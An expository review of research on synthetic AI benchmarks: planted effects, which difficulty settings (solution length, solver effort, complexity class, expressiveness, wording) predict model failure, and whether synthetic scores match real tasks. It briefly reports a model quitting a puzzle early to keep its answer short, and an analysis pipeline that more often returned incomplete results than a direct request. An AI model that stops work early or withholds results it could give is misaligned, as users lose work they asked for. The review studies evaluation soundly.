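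Researchers can also use planted effects to check AI-written analysis code before running it on real data. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a system that writes analysis code and runs it on simulated data with a known effect and on up to three versions that violate an assumption of the method. The code is supposed to recover the effect and flag the violations. On 33 real studies, the system's estimates were not consistently closer to the benchmark's than those from a single request to Claude Opus 4.6. The system more often reported a problem or gave an incomplete result where the single request would have returned an estimate without comment.

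## Which difficulty settings predict AI failure

In a dataset with a planted effect, the designer can calculate how much a smaller sample lowers an ideal analyst's chance of detecting the effect. Few puzzles allow such a calculation, so designers use indirect measures of difficulty, such as the number of moves in the solution or the effort a conventional solver needs. They assume that AI systems will fail more often as these measures rise. Researchers have tested this assumption for several measures, some far more thoroughly than others.

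### Solution length and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the best-known test of solution length, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles at increasing sizes (*The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025). The models had to write out every move, with 25 attempts per size, and most had up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves and failed any attempt with an illegal one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably carry out an exact procedure.

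Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the models were running into output limits. The first version assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would limit it to puzzles of six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. If a model writes the list once, at about 10 tokens per move, solutions for up to 12 disks fit in 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before that. The revised comment argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that stopped to avoid making its answer too long.

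Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. Such a program is a standard textbook exercise, so this is good evidence that the models knew the method, but it shows little about whether they could carry it out step by step for thousands of moves.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the errors come early. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023, too early for an output limit to be the cause.

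However, the error-compounding formula also predicts early errors. If the chance of error per move is constant, the average number of moves before the first error doesn't depend on the length of the full solution. But at a constant rate, a model whose first error typically comes near move 45 would complete the 31 moves needed for five disks only about 50 to 60% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them. Solution length mattered, but the model's error rate per move therefore probably also rose with the number of disks, perhaps because short solutions are common in training text.

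Two of the other arguments in the reply are weaker than they look. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out random sampling of words as the main cause because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed without it. But the puzzle has only one starting position per size, so without randomness a model gives practically the same answer each time, and each size amounts to a single trial. They also gave models a solution method for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces on a line must swap ends, and again saw no improvement. That method tries every move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search.

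### Asking for a few moves at a time

Asking for shorter replies did not prevent failure on larger puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the last one had reached. In ten runs at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. In most runs, they made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

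In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. Both models failed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made there. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, and both models are now old.

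These experiments make an output limit an unlikely explanation for the collapse at eight disks. Errors could still compound, though, since one wrong move at any stage could spoil a run by Gemini. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the MAKER system completed the puzzle with 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. As with the checked steps in an earlier example, the right software around a model can prevent errors from accumulating, which makes the number of moves a much weaker predictor of failure.

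### Comparing different puzzles

Solution length predicts failure within the Tower of Hanoi, but predicts it poorly across different puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that took 10 to 25 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

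River Crossing also had a fault in its planted answers. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original experiment had scored models as failing on these unsolvable instances. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them and noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzle with solvable instances only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The large instances are easy because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their own agent. Each extra pair only adds another round trip. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few plans work. In this puzzle, how tightly the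 rules restricted the solution predicted failure better than the solution's length did.

The compounding formula would explain the difference between these puzzles only if the error rate per move differed greatly between them. That rate depends on how hard each move is to choose. In the Tower of Hanoi, as Lawsen notes, a simple rule gives the next move, while in the tight version of River Crossing a legal move may bring the solver no closer to a solution.

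Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six later or comparable models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy was high on small instances but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differed by puzzle. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually, and take a sudden collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But they also give the compounding formula, under which a constant error rate produces such a collapse. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, so any declining curve has one, even if the decline is gradual.

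The study's program for checking Checker Jumping solutions also has a fault. The rules allow a jump only over a piece of the opposite colour, but the published procedure accepts a jump over any piece, so it could pass an illegal solution. The study shows that some models after 2025's first wave still failed as puzzles grew, but all six models have since been superseded, so it is a poor guide to where the strongest systems of late 2026 would fail.

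### Solver effort

For logic formulas, designers usually measure difficulty by a solver's effort. On random formulas, this effort peaks near the satisfiability threshold and changes with clause density, so a model that fails near the threshold may be reacting to either. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built formulas in which density and solver effort don't change together.

Each formula starts from a network of points and links. Every link is a variable, and every point has a rule requiring either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Each link touches two points, so adding up the true links at every point counts each one twice and must give an even total. Verma chose the rules so that the total has to be odd, which makes every formula unsatisfiable.

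Some of the networks were ladders, with two rails joined by rungs. A solver can work along a ladder while keeping track of only a few variables at a time. The others were expanders, which have no narrow place where a solver could split the problem, and the number of steps standard solvers need grows exponentially with the expander's size. Both types of formula have nearly the same density and at most three literals per clause. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many contradictions on expanders as on ladders, and expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

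Verma then tested three models on 60 formulas of each type, asking whether each formula was satisfiable. The table gives the share of correct answers and includes two sets of random formulas for comparison.

| Model | Ladder (easy for solvers) | Expander (hard for solvers) | Ladder minus expander | Random, unsatisfiable | Random, satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 18% | +20 points | 27% | 92% |
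| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 53% | −32 points | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 30% | +17 points | 2% | 38% |

Solver effort did not predict which formulas the models failed on. Going by solver effort, every model should have done better on ladders, but Llama 4 Maverick did much worse, and the gap across all three models was only 1.7 points, well within chance. Among the unsatisfiable formulas, the random ones were easiest for Glucose at larger sizes, but two of the three models got almost none of them right.

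The amount of reasoning did not follow solver effort either. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, used a median of 9,998 tokens on ladders and 8,385 on expanders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it used somewhat more on expanders, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is a weaker test than the 51-fold gap suggests. The models were tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because accuracy approached a floor on larger ones. Up to 24 variables, Glucose reached only three to four times as many contradictions on expanders. None of the models was a frontier model, and a further model, GPT-OSS-120B, was excluded because it gave no usable answer to 78% of the questions.

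The yes-or-no format is also a problem. Every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100% on both. Llama 4 Maverick called practically all the random formulas satisfiable, whether they were or not, and Llama 3.3 called about three-quarters of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues found the same bias towards "satisfiable" in most of their models. The Llama models' scores may therefore depend more on how readily each type of formula led them to answer "unsatisfiable" than on any search for a proof. Verma could have made a satisfiable version of each ladder and expander formula by reversing the rule at a single point, which makes the total even.

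A solver's effort also depends on its method. Adding up all the parity rules, as in Gaussian elimination, immediately exposes the contradiction in both types of formula. Expanders would be no harder than ladders for a model that used the parity structure, however long Glucose took on them. Verma similarly concludes that classical hardness depends on both the instance and the solver, and that a designer must show that it carries over to a model.

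Verma cites some contrary evidence from Jiang and Cai (2026), who found that model performance differed substantially between families of parity formulas built on different networks. The formulas also differed in length and number of variables, so network structure may not be the cause.

### Complexity class

Complexity class is a coarser measure because it describes a whole type of problem, not a single instance. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., 2026) pairs NP-complete problems with close relatives in P. In one pair, the task is to colour a network so that linked points have different colours, with three colours allowed in the NP-complete version and two in the other. Another pairs 3-SAT with 2-SAT. The dataset has 12 such families and 2,114 problem statements. The model has to write a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

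All 12 models did worse on the NP-complete tasks, averaging 35.4% against 63.8% on the others. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% on the NP-complete tasks and 94.4% on the others. Scores were lower on the NP-complete tasks in 137 of the 144 combinations of model and task family.

Slow programs explain little of the lower accuracy on NP-complete problems. Increasing the time limit from one second to ten raised accuracy on these problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Of the failed test cases, 44% were crashes, 33% were wrong answers and 23% ran out of time. Nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or cut-off code. Exact programs for NP-complete problems may be harder to write correctly, a kind of difficulty that NP-completeness doesn't measure.

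Complexity class also poorly predicted how hard individual problem families were. Models scored 64.4% on the NP-complete version of three-way matching but 26.7% on the P version of edge colouring. The two versions of edge colouring were about equally hard, while scores on the two versions of job scheduling were 28.6% and 73.6%.

Part of the gap also came from wording. Sayeedi and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite each statement to remove textbook cues, until a panel of four models failed or the process reached its limit. The gap between the two classes fell from 24.6 points on the original wording to 14.5 on the last rewritten versions. Familiar phrasing apparently helped more with the problems in P, but these also went through more rounds of rewriting on average (6.6 against 5.0), which may partly explain why their scores fell further.

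The rewriting could also have invalidated some planted answers. Human reviewers checked a sample of 480 statements and judged 20 unfaithful to the original problem, and Sayeedi and colleagues removed them. If the statements outside the sample have the same error rate, about 70 unfaithful ones remain. That is too few to explain the gap between the classes, but enough to affect a comparison between two models with similar scores.

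### Logical expressiveness

A logic puzzle can become harder because its proof is longer or because its rules have a richer form. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced ScaleLogic, a generator that varies proof length and rule form separately. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties, then offers four statements, exactly one of which follows from them.

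The generator works backwards from each statement, creating premises that imply it, then premises for those premises, down to a chosen depth. Each new premise uses a property that appears nowhere else, so every statement starts with only one possible proof. The generator then breaks three of the four proofs by removing or reversing one fact or rule in each, and adds a few irrelevant rules.

Expressiveness, the range of reasoning steps the rules allow, has five levels. The simplest has only "if-then" rules. The others add "and", "not", "or" and finally rules about everyone, such as "anyone who is a cat is a mammal".

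Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They counted the training steps T that it needed to reach 90% accuracy at depth D, and fitted the curve

T = a × D^γ

where a is a constant and γ says how fast the cost grows with depth. With "if-then" rules alone, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. At the most expressive level γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth multiplied the training by about six. The exponent rose at every level in between. An 8-billion-parameter model gave the same order, as did a model from another company at the three levels tested.

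This is good evidence that greater expressiveness makes it harder to learn to reason to a given depth, at least in small models. However, "and" lets a step have several premises, so a proof of the same depth can contain more steps. Wang and colleagues report that the order of the levels held when they checked for such differences.

The exponent γ also depends on the training method. At the level with "and", it was 1.33 when depth increased gradually during training and 2.36 when the model saw only the deepest problems. That difference is much larger than the one between the levels with "and" (1.67) and "not" (1.77).

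Wang and colleagues gave six larger, finished models 30 puzzles at each depth. All got worse as depth rose. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20, while a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was still above chance at depth 32. These results support depth as a predictor of failure, but they cannot show whether expressiveness also predicts it, because the study tested these models only at the most expressive level.

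Training also changes the depth at which models fail. Small models trained on puzzles up to depth 12 or 14 could solve deeper ones, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the maximum training depth. The same depth can therefore be easy or impossible for models of equal size, depending on their training.

### Human difficulty

Tasks that are harder for people are sometimes also harder for models. In the published scores for eight tasks from *Hero's Journey*, the text adventure described earlier, people's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with those of GPT-5.4 mini and 0.70 with those of GPT-OSS-120B. But the human scores come from only seven people and varied much less than GPT-5.4 mini's. Tasks that were slightly harder for people were often far harder for the model.

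On other tests, the order of difficulty is reversed for models. Shojaee and colleagues found that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, than on the 2024 edition, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models did worse. The researchers suggest that the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. If so, the human scores were an accurate guide to difficulty, but exposure to the questions had a larger effect on the models' scores.

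The ARC-AGI results show that human difficulty becomes less useful for predicting AI failure as models improve. On average, people took about ten times as long per task on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1. The updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 16 points lower on ARC-AGI-2, and the stronger GPT-6.2 scored only 3 points lower. Flash still failed about four times as often on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-6.2 about three times as often, so the test that was harder for people was also harder for both models. But GPT-6.2 failed so few tasks that human difficulty could no longer predict which ones it would fail.

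Flash did far worse on ARC-AGI-3, although members of the public had beaten every game in it. Human effort measures how hard a task is for someone with human memory, experience and patience. A model may lack one of these and far exceed people in another, so the tasks that match the human difficulty ranking can change with each new system.

### Surface form and familiarity

The clearest tests of familiarity change how a well-known puzzle looks without changing its answer. Verma did this with pigeonhole formulas, which state that a number of pigeons fit into one fewer holes with no two sharing. These formulas are always unsatisfiable and have been a standard example in logic for decades. For each of five sizes, Verma kept the usual version and made 15 others by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses. A solver's shortest proof is the same length for every version.

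Llama 3.3 identified the usual versions of all five pigeonhole formulas as unsatisfiable, but only 7% of the altered versions. Llama 4 Maverick failed at four of the five sizes with either version. Changing the names should not affect a model that works out the answer from the clauses, so Llama 3.3 had probably recognised the usual layout. It also called 19% of satisfiable formulas "unsatisfiable" when they resembled pigeonhole formulas, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. However, the comparison between usual and altered versions rests on five base formulas, and the effect appeared in only one of the two models.

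Sayeedi and colleagues tested more models, using rewritten programming problems. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems in P and from 61.4% to 41.9% on NP-complete ones. But besides renaming things, the rewriting could bury the objective, add true but irrelevant constraints, or make an easy problem look as though it needed advanced methods. The rewritten statements averaged 378 words, so reading them correctly became part of the task. The process also kept rewriting until the panel failed, which favours wording that happens to mislead models.

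Familiarity may also explain part of the Tower of Hanoi result. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did better on it than on River Crossing because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. They didn't test this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with 100 pairs, which suggests that rarity alone doesn't make a puzzle hard.

Surface form is harder to use as a difficulty setting than size, because nobody can rank wordings by unfamiliarity in advance. A designer can still measure its effect by writing each instance in several equivalent forms. If a model's score changes sharply between forms, the model has a weakness that a single average would hide.

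### How the predictors compare

| Predictor | Main evidence | Models tested | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution length within one puzzle | Accuracy falls as Hanoi disks are added, but not as pairs are added in River Crossing with a boat for four | Mostly 2025 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strong if each added step can go wrong |
| Solution length across puzzles | Success with about 100 Hanoi moves, failure with 11 river crossings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Weak |
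| Solver effort | Gaps of +20, −32 and +17 points on matched formulas | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 | No support so far, from a limited test |
| Complexity class | 35.4% on NP-complete problems, 63.8% on relatives in P | 12 models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol | Moderate on average, poor for single families |
| Logical expressiveness | Training cost grows faster with depth when rules are richer | Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Ministral 3B | Strong for training cost, untested for finished models |
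| Human difficulty | Similar ranking in *Hero's Journey*, reversed on two mathematics exams | Several, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6.2 | Mixed, and less useful for stronger models |
| Surface form | A 93-point drop for one model after relabelling, average drops of 20 to 30 points after rewriting | Two Llama models; 12 models up to GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong effect, but it varies by model |

### Testing a difficulty setting

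A designer can find out what a setting does by changing it alone. Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi lengthens the solution, enlarges the position the model must track and uses more tokens, all at the same time. ScaleLogic's separate controls for depth and rules isolate effects better, as do Verma's paired networks. The designer still has to check that the mix of instances hasn't changed, as it did in the Countdown puzzles when a limit on the result filtered out most multiplications.

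The token budget and tools should stay the same at every level, and the budget should be large enough that few runs reach it. Otherwise, scores may fall only because runs hit the limit. In Verma's test of Nemotron 3 Ultra, all 28 usable replies on the random unsatisfiable formulas reached the limit, so the test could not measure how much reasoning those formulas needed. The share of runs cut off at each level is therefore worth reporting.

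Some evaluations vary how the model works through a task. *LEAD* (2026) describes one that uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the same rules and solution strategy in every prompt. In one condition the model restarts from the current position and completes as many moves as it can, and in another it sees only the current position and makes a single move.

The next step is to compare the scores with the compounding formula. Suppose a model solves 80% of instances with 50 steps. If errors are independent and equally likely at each step, it should solve 0.8² = 64% of instances with 100 steps and 0.8⁴ = 41% of those with 200. With 100 instances per size, chance moves each score by about five points, so a score of 62% at 100 steps is what extra length alone would produce. A score of 40% means that something besides the number of steps got harder, such as keeping track of a larger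 position. A score of 78% suggests that the model corrects its mistakes or that the extra steps are unusually easy. The comparison works only at sizes where the score is not near its floor or ceiling.

Testing several versions of each instance, with different names and order, shows whether the difficulty setting or the wording causes a failure. These versions are not independent trials, so Verma analysed his 75 relabelled formulas as five, the number of originals they came from. He decided in advance what would count as support, including a gap of at least 20 points in two of the three models, to avoid choosing a favourable threshold afterwards.

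Finally, the test needs several models, including a strong one. If Verma had tested only Llama 3.3, he would have found that formulas hard for a solver were also harder for the model, by 20 points. Testing only Llama 4 Maverick would have suggested the opposite.

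## Whether synthetic difficulty resembles real difficulty

Even if a designer knows which settings make a generated task harder for a model, real work may not get harder for it in the same way. This is a problem of ecological validity, or whether test results hold for real tasks. It is separate from construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it names. Suppose a company wants a model to reconcile its accounts. A generator that asks for the sum of 500 numbers has good construct validity as a test of long, accurate addition, but it may be a poor guide to reconciling accounts, where entries are missing or mislabelled. A test made from the company's own books would be closer to the job, but if the grader favoured long replies, the test would partly measure wordiness.

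The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term "ecological validity", used it more narrowly. He meant how reliably a cue that a person can perceive, such as an object's apparent size, indicates something in the surroundings that the person can't perceive directly, such as the object's distance.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used constructed tasks and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately.

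Questions taken from the real world can be unrealistic too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward ones.

### Industrial and random logic formulas

The oldest evidence on this question comes from SAT solvers. These programs fail on random 3-SAT formulas of fairly modest size near the satisfiability threshold, yet they solve many much larger formulas from chip verification, planning and scheduling. In this case, the synthetic problems are harder than real ones of the same size.

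In 2003 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman published ten challenges for research on Boolean satisfiability. The tenth was to build a generator whose instances behave more like real ones when a solver works on them (quoted in *HardSATGEN*, Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). Meeting it required finding out how generated formulas differ from real ones.

In *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016), Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues turned each formula into a network whose points are variables, with a link between two variables that appear in the same clause. They then measured the network's modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups of points minus the share expected by chance. For example, if two triangles are joined by a single link, six of the seven links, or 86%, lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the link ends, so a link placed at random would fall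 inside one of them 50% of the time, and the modularity is 0.36.

An analysis of about 300 industrial SAT formulas in 18 families found an average modularity between 0.56 and 0.97 in 17 of the families, and 0.24 in the other, which came from an attack on a cipher. Random 3-SAT formulas at density 4.25 scored between 0.15 and 0.19, whether they had a hundred variables or a million. Most industrial formulas therefore consist of clusters of closely related variables with few links between clusters, while random formulas have no such clusters.

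Solvers can exploit this kind of structure. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy, 2017) reports that many industrial formulas also have a small set of variables that make the rest easy once the solver has set them. A solver that learns from its contradictions can concentrate on these variables, but random formulas have no comparable set. The paper also reports that solvers that do well on industrial formulas do badly on random ones, and vice versa. The field's competitions therefore rank solvers separately for the two kinds.

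Modularity explains only part of this difference. It correlates with running time on industrial formulas, but among random formulas it changes smoothly with density, even at the threshold, where formulas are hardest to solve.

### Building more realistic formulas

A generator can copy one measured property of real problems without copying their difficulty. In most industrial SAT formulas, a few variables appear very often and most appear rarely. Ansótegui and colleagues imitate this by choosing the i-th variable with probability proportional to i^(−β). With β = 0, every variable is equally likely, which gives ordinary random SAT. With β = 0.5, 10,000 variables and 4.25 clauses per variable, the most common variable is expected to appear about 640 times and a typical one about nine times, compared with about 13 times for each variable in ordinary random 3-SAT.

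Raising β makes this pattern stronger, but the paper's analysis suggests that when β is above 2/3, most unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas of this type contain a contradiction among a few clauses, which is usually easy to find. A setting meant to make formulas more realistic can therefore make them trivial to solve.

Later generators learned from real formulas by splitting them into small pieces and training a neural network to merge the pieces into new formulas. The new formulas resembled the originals on several structural measures, but Li and colleagues report that generators trained on formulas that took several hundred seconds to solve typically produced formulas that took only seconds. They argue that because the pieces were so small, the network merged them into similar, tree-like patterns, which suit the way modern solvers backtrack.

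Li and colleagues' own generator, HardSATGEN, starts from an unsatisfiable industrial formula and keeps its core, a subset of clauses that can't all be satisfied together. It shuffles the core's variables, clauses and signs, then builds other clauses around it, first within clusters and then between them. They describe this as the first method to match the difficulty of industrial formulas. However, much of the difficulty comes from the original core. The generator produces variants of a known hard problem, which are useful for tuning a solver but don't show that anyone can create realistic difficulty from scratch.

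### Comparing scores on synthetic and real versions

For AI models, the most direct evidence comes from giving the same models synthetic and real versions of a task. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) did this in *SCICOQA* with mismatches between scientific papers and their code. They collected 92 real mismatches that researchers had reported in online discussions of the code or in published attempts to reproduce a paper. They then had GPT-5 plant 543 more by editing the code of 204 papers. Each of 22 models read a paper with its code and listed the mismatches it found, and a judge model checked whether the list included the known ones.

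The models' scores on the real and planted sets had a correlation of 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini tied for the best score on the real set, at 46.7%. GPT-5 scored 70.0% on the planted set.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. A model explores each world without a goal, then predicts hidden parts of the grid, detects a change in the rules, or reaches a target arrangement. The paper compares six models' scores with their published results on other tests, using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems reported in real software projects, and 0.26 with the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition.

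AutumnBench scores correlate more strongly with SWE-bench Verified than with AIME. This fits the idea that learning how a world works resembles learning how a piece of software works, but the contrast depends heavily on one model, Qwen3-235B, which came last on AutumnBench and second on AIME. Without it, the correlation with AIME rises from 0.26 to 0.70, and the one with SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.80. Warrier and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small.

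Two other comparisons use synthetic prompts without planted answers and a judge model to grade the replies. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that match activities in a US government database of jobs. They also had a model play workers in those jobs and write prompts. For 20 activities with both kinds of prompt, ten models' scores on the real and synthetic prompts had an average rank correlation of 0.67.

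Synthetic prompts for different activities produced more similar model rankings, with an average agreement of 0.86. The rankings therefore depended more on whether the prompts were synthetic or real than on which activity they covered. Part of this may be noise, since each benchmark had only 50 prompts and real requests are more varied.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,320 prompts, made by varying the language, formality and apparent medical knowledge of 60 low-risk medical questions. It compares the results with those on 300 real posts, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The rank correlations between the two sets of results ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across four measures of missing information.

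MIRA's main finding is that models give slightly less complete answers to questions in less expert wording. The comparison with real posts only tests whether the models rank in the same order, so it doesn't confirm that finding outside the benchmark.

The table adds a rough 95% range for each correlation, calculated with a standard approximation. The approximation is crude with only six models, and it treats MIRA's ten points as independent even though each model contributes two.

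| Comparison | Data points | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted and real code mismatches (Baumgärtner and Gurevych) | 22 models | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Grid worlds and SWE-bench Verified (Warrier and colleagues) | 6 models | 0.89 | 0.3 to 0.99 |
| Grid worlds and AIME (Warrier and colleagues) | 6 models | 0.26 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
| Synthetic and real work prompts (Wan and colleagues) | 10 models, averaged over 20 activities | 0.67 | – |
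| Synthetic and real medical questions (Xu and colleagues) | 5 models in 2 languages | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.15 to 0.93 for the lowest, 0.53 to 0.97 for the highest |

### Why the same order can hide different scores

Models' scores on planted and real errors can be highly correlated but far apart. If three models find 20%, 30% and 40% of real errors and 45%, 55% and 65% of planted ones, the correlation is 1, although the planted set overstates each model's detection rate by 25 percentage points. A buyer could use the planted set to choose the best of the three models, but would greatly underestimate how many real errors it would miss.

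The planted mismatches between paper and code in SciCoQA were easier to spot than the real ones, partly because the mix of types differed. Models had the most trouble spotting things that the code does but the paper leaves out, and these omissions made up half of the real cases from reproduction attempts. Plain differences between paper and code made up 78% of the planted cases, compared with 55% of the real ones.

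Planted mismatches were also easier to find without the paper. The best models' recall fell by 48% on the real set and by 31% on the planted one when Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave them only the code. Some of GPT-5's edits may have looked odd next to the surrounding code, a clue that is less common in real mismatches.

The model that plants the errors may also have an advantage in finding them. GPT-5 did disproportionately well on the planted set, and without the GPT-5 family the correlation rises to 0.98. Baumgärtner and Gurevych recommend using only the real set to judge how good a model is, and the planted set to compare models.

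The real set is also a selected sample. It contains only mismatches that somebody noticed and reported, and the researchers used two models to help confirm them. When they checked the models' other findings on 20 papers by hand, they ended up with 129 distinct mismatches, most of which were not on any list. The real set may therefore lack the mismatches that are hardest to notice.

### How general ability inflates agreement

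Two tests can rank models alike only because some models are better at nearly everything. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent component specific to the test. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of G and the specific component with one of S, the correlation between the two tests is

G² / (G² + S²)

Suppose differences in general ability give models' scores a standard deviation of 20 points on both a synthetic test and a real one, and skills specific to each test add an independent standard deviation of 8 points. The scores then have a correlation of 0.86, although the tests share nothing except general ability. If the models are all of similar strength, so that the standard deviation from general ability is 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.28. A researcher can therefore get a high correlation by including some weak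 old models.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks, which range from science questions to simulated customer service. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single factor accounted for about three-quarters of the benchmarks' shared variation, and the model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

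A synthetic test should therefore correlate with its real counterpart more strongly than two unrelated benchmarks correlate with each other. For Zhu's models, unrelated benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. The correlations for work prompts (0.67) and medical questions (0.71) are below that average. The correlation for grid worlds is 0.89, but its range is too wide to tell whether it exceeds 0.79. Only SciCoQA's range lies wholly above 0.79. The comparison is rough because each study used different models, and Zhu's average may be too high a standard for ten models of similar strength.

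A better test is whether the synthetic score predicts the real one more accurately than general ability does. Wan and colleagues came closest to this. They made synthetic benchmarks for 43 occupations and compared them with GDPval, a benchmark of tasks that professionals wrote from their own jobs. The average rank correlation was 0.67, the same as in the separate result for work activities. In most comparisons, the synthetic benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks, which is modest evidence that they captured something specific to the occupation.

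Zhu found that an average of a model's other scores already explained 77% of the variation in four benchmarks of professional and agent work, so there may be little room for improvement. A richer summary of those scores raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove much of the shared trend but leave fewer models to compare.

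### Training on generated tasks

Another way to check resemblance is to see whether a system that trains on generated tasks also improves on real ones. SAT researchers do this by tuning a solver's settings on generated formulas and then testing it on industrial ones. Li and colleagues found that, by their own measure, HardSATGEN's formulas guided this tuning more than twice as well as those of the best earlier generators.

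The evidence for language models is thinner. He et al. reported that training on their model-written puzzles improved another model's results on outside tests of reasoning and mathematics. Study guides from Merlin-Bench's synthetic cases, however, made little difference on two outside benchmarks. Neither result measures how well a model does a complete job.

A model trained on puzzles may improve on an outside test because it learned to check its work, or only because it learned to write longer answers and follow the required format. Telling these apart requires a control model that had the same amount of training on unrelated tasks. How much the outside test differs from the training tasks also matters. Success on a new seed is weaker evidence of transfer than success on a larger instance, an unfamiliar family of puzzles or a real document. Even problems of the same kind can be hard when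 they come from a second generator, as they were for Lample and Charton's integration models.

A model's score on a generated test is harder to interpret once developers have trained the model on the generator. Suppose three models score 30%, 50% and 70% on a generated test and 20%, 35% and 50% on the real task, so they rank in the same order on both. The weakest model's developer then trains it on the generator, which raises its score to 80% on the generated test but only to 22% on the real task. It now ranks first on the generated test and last on the real task, and the rank correlation across the three models falls from 1 to −0.5.

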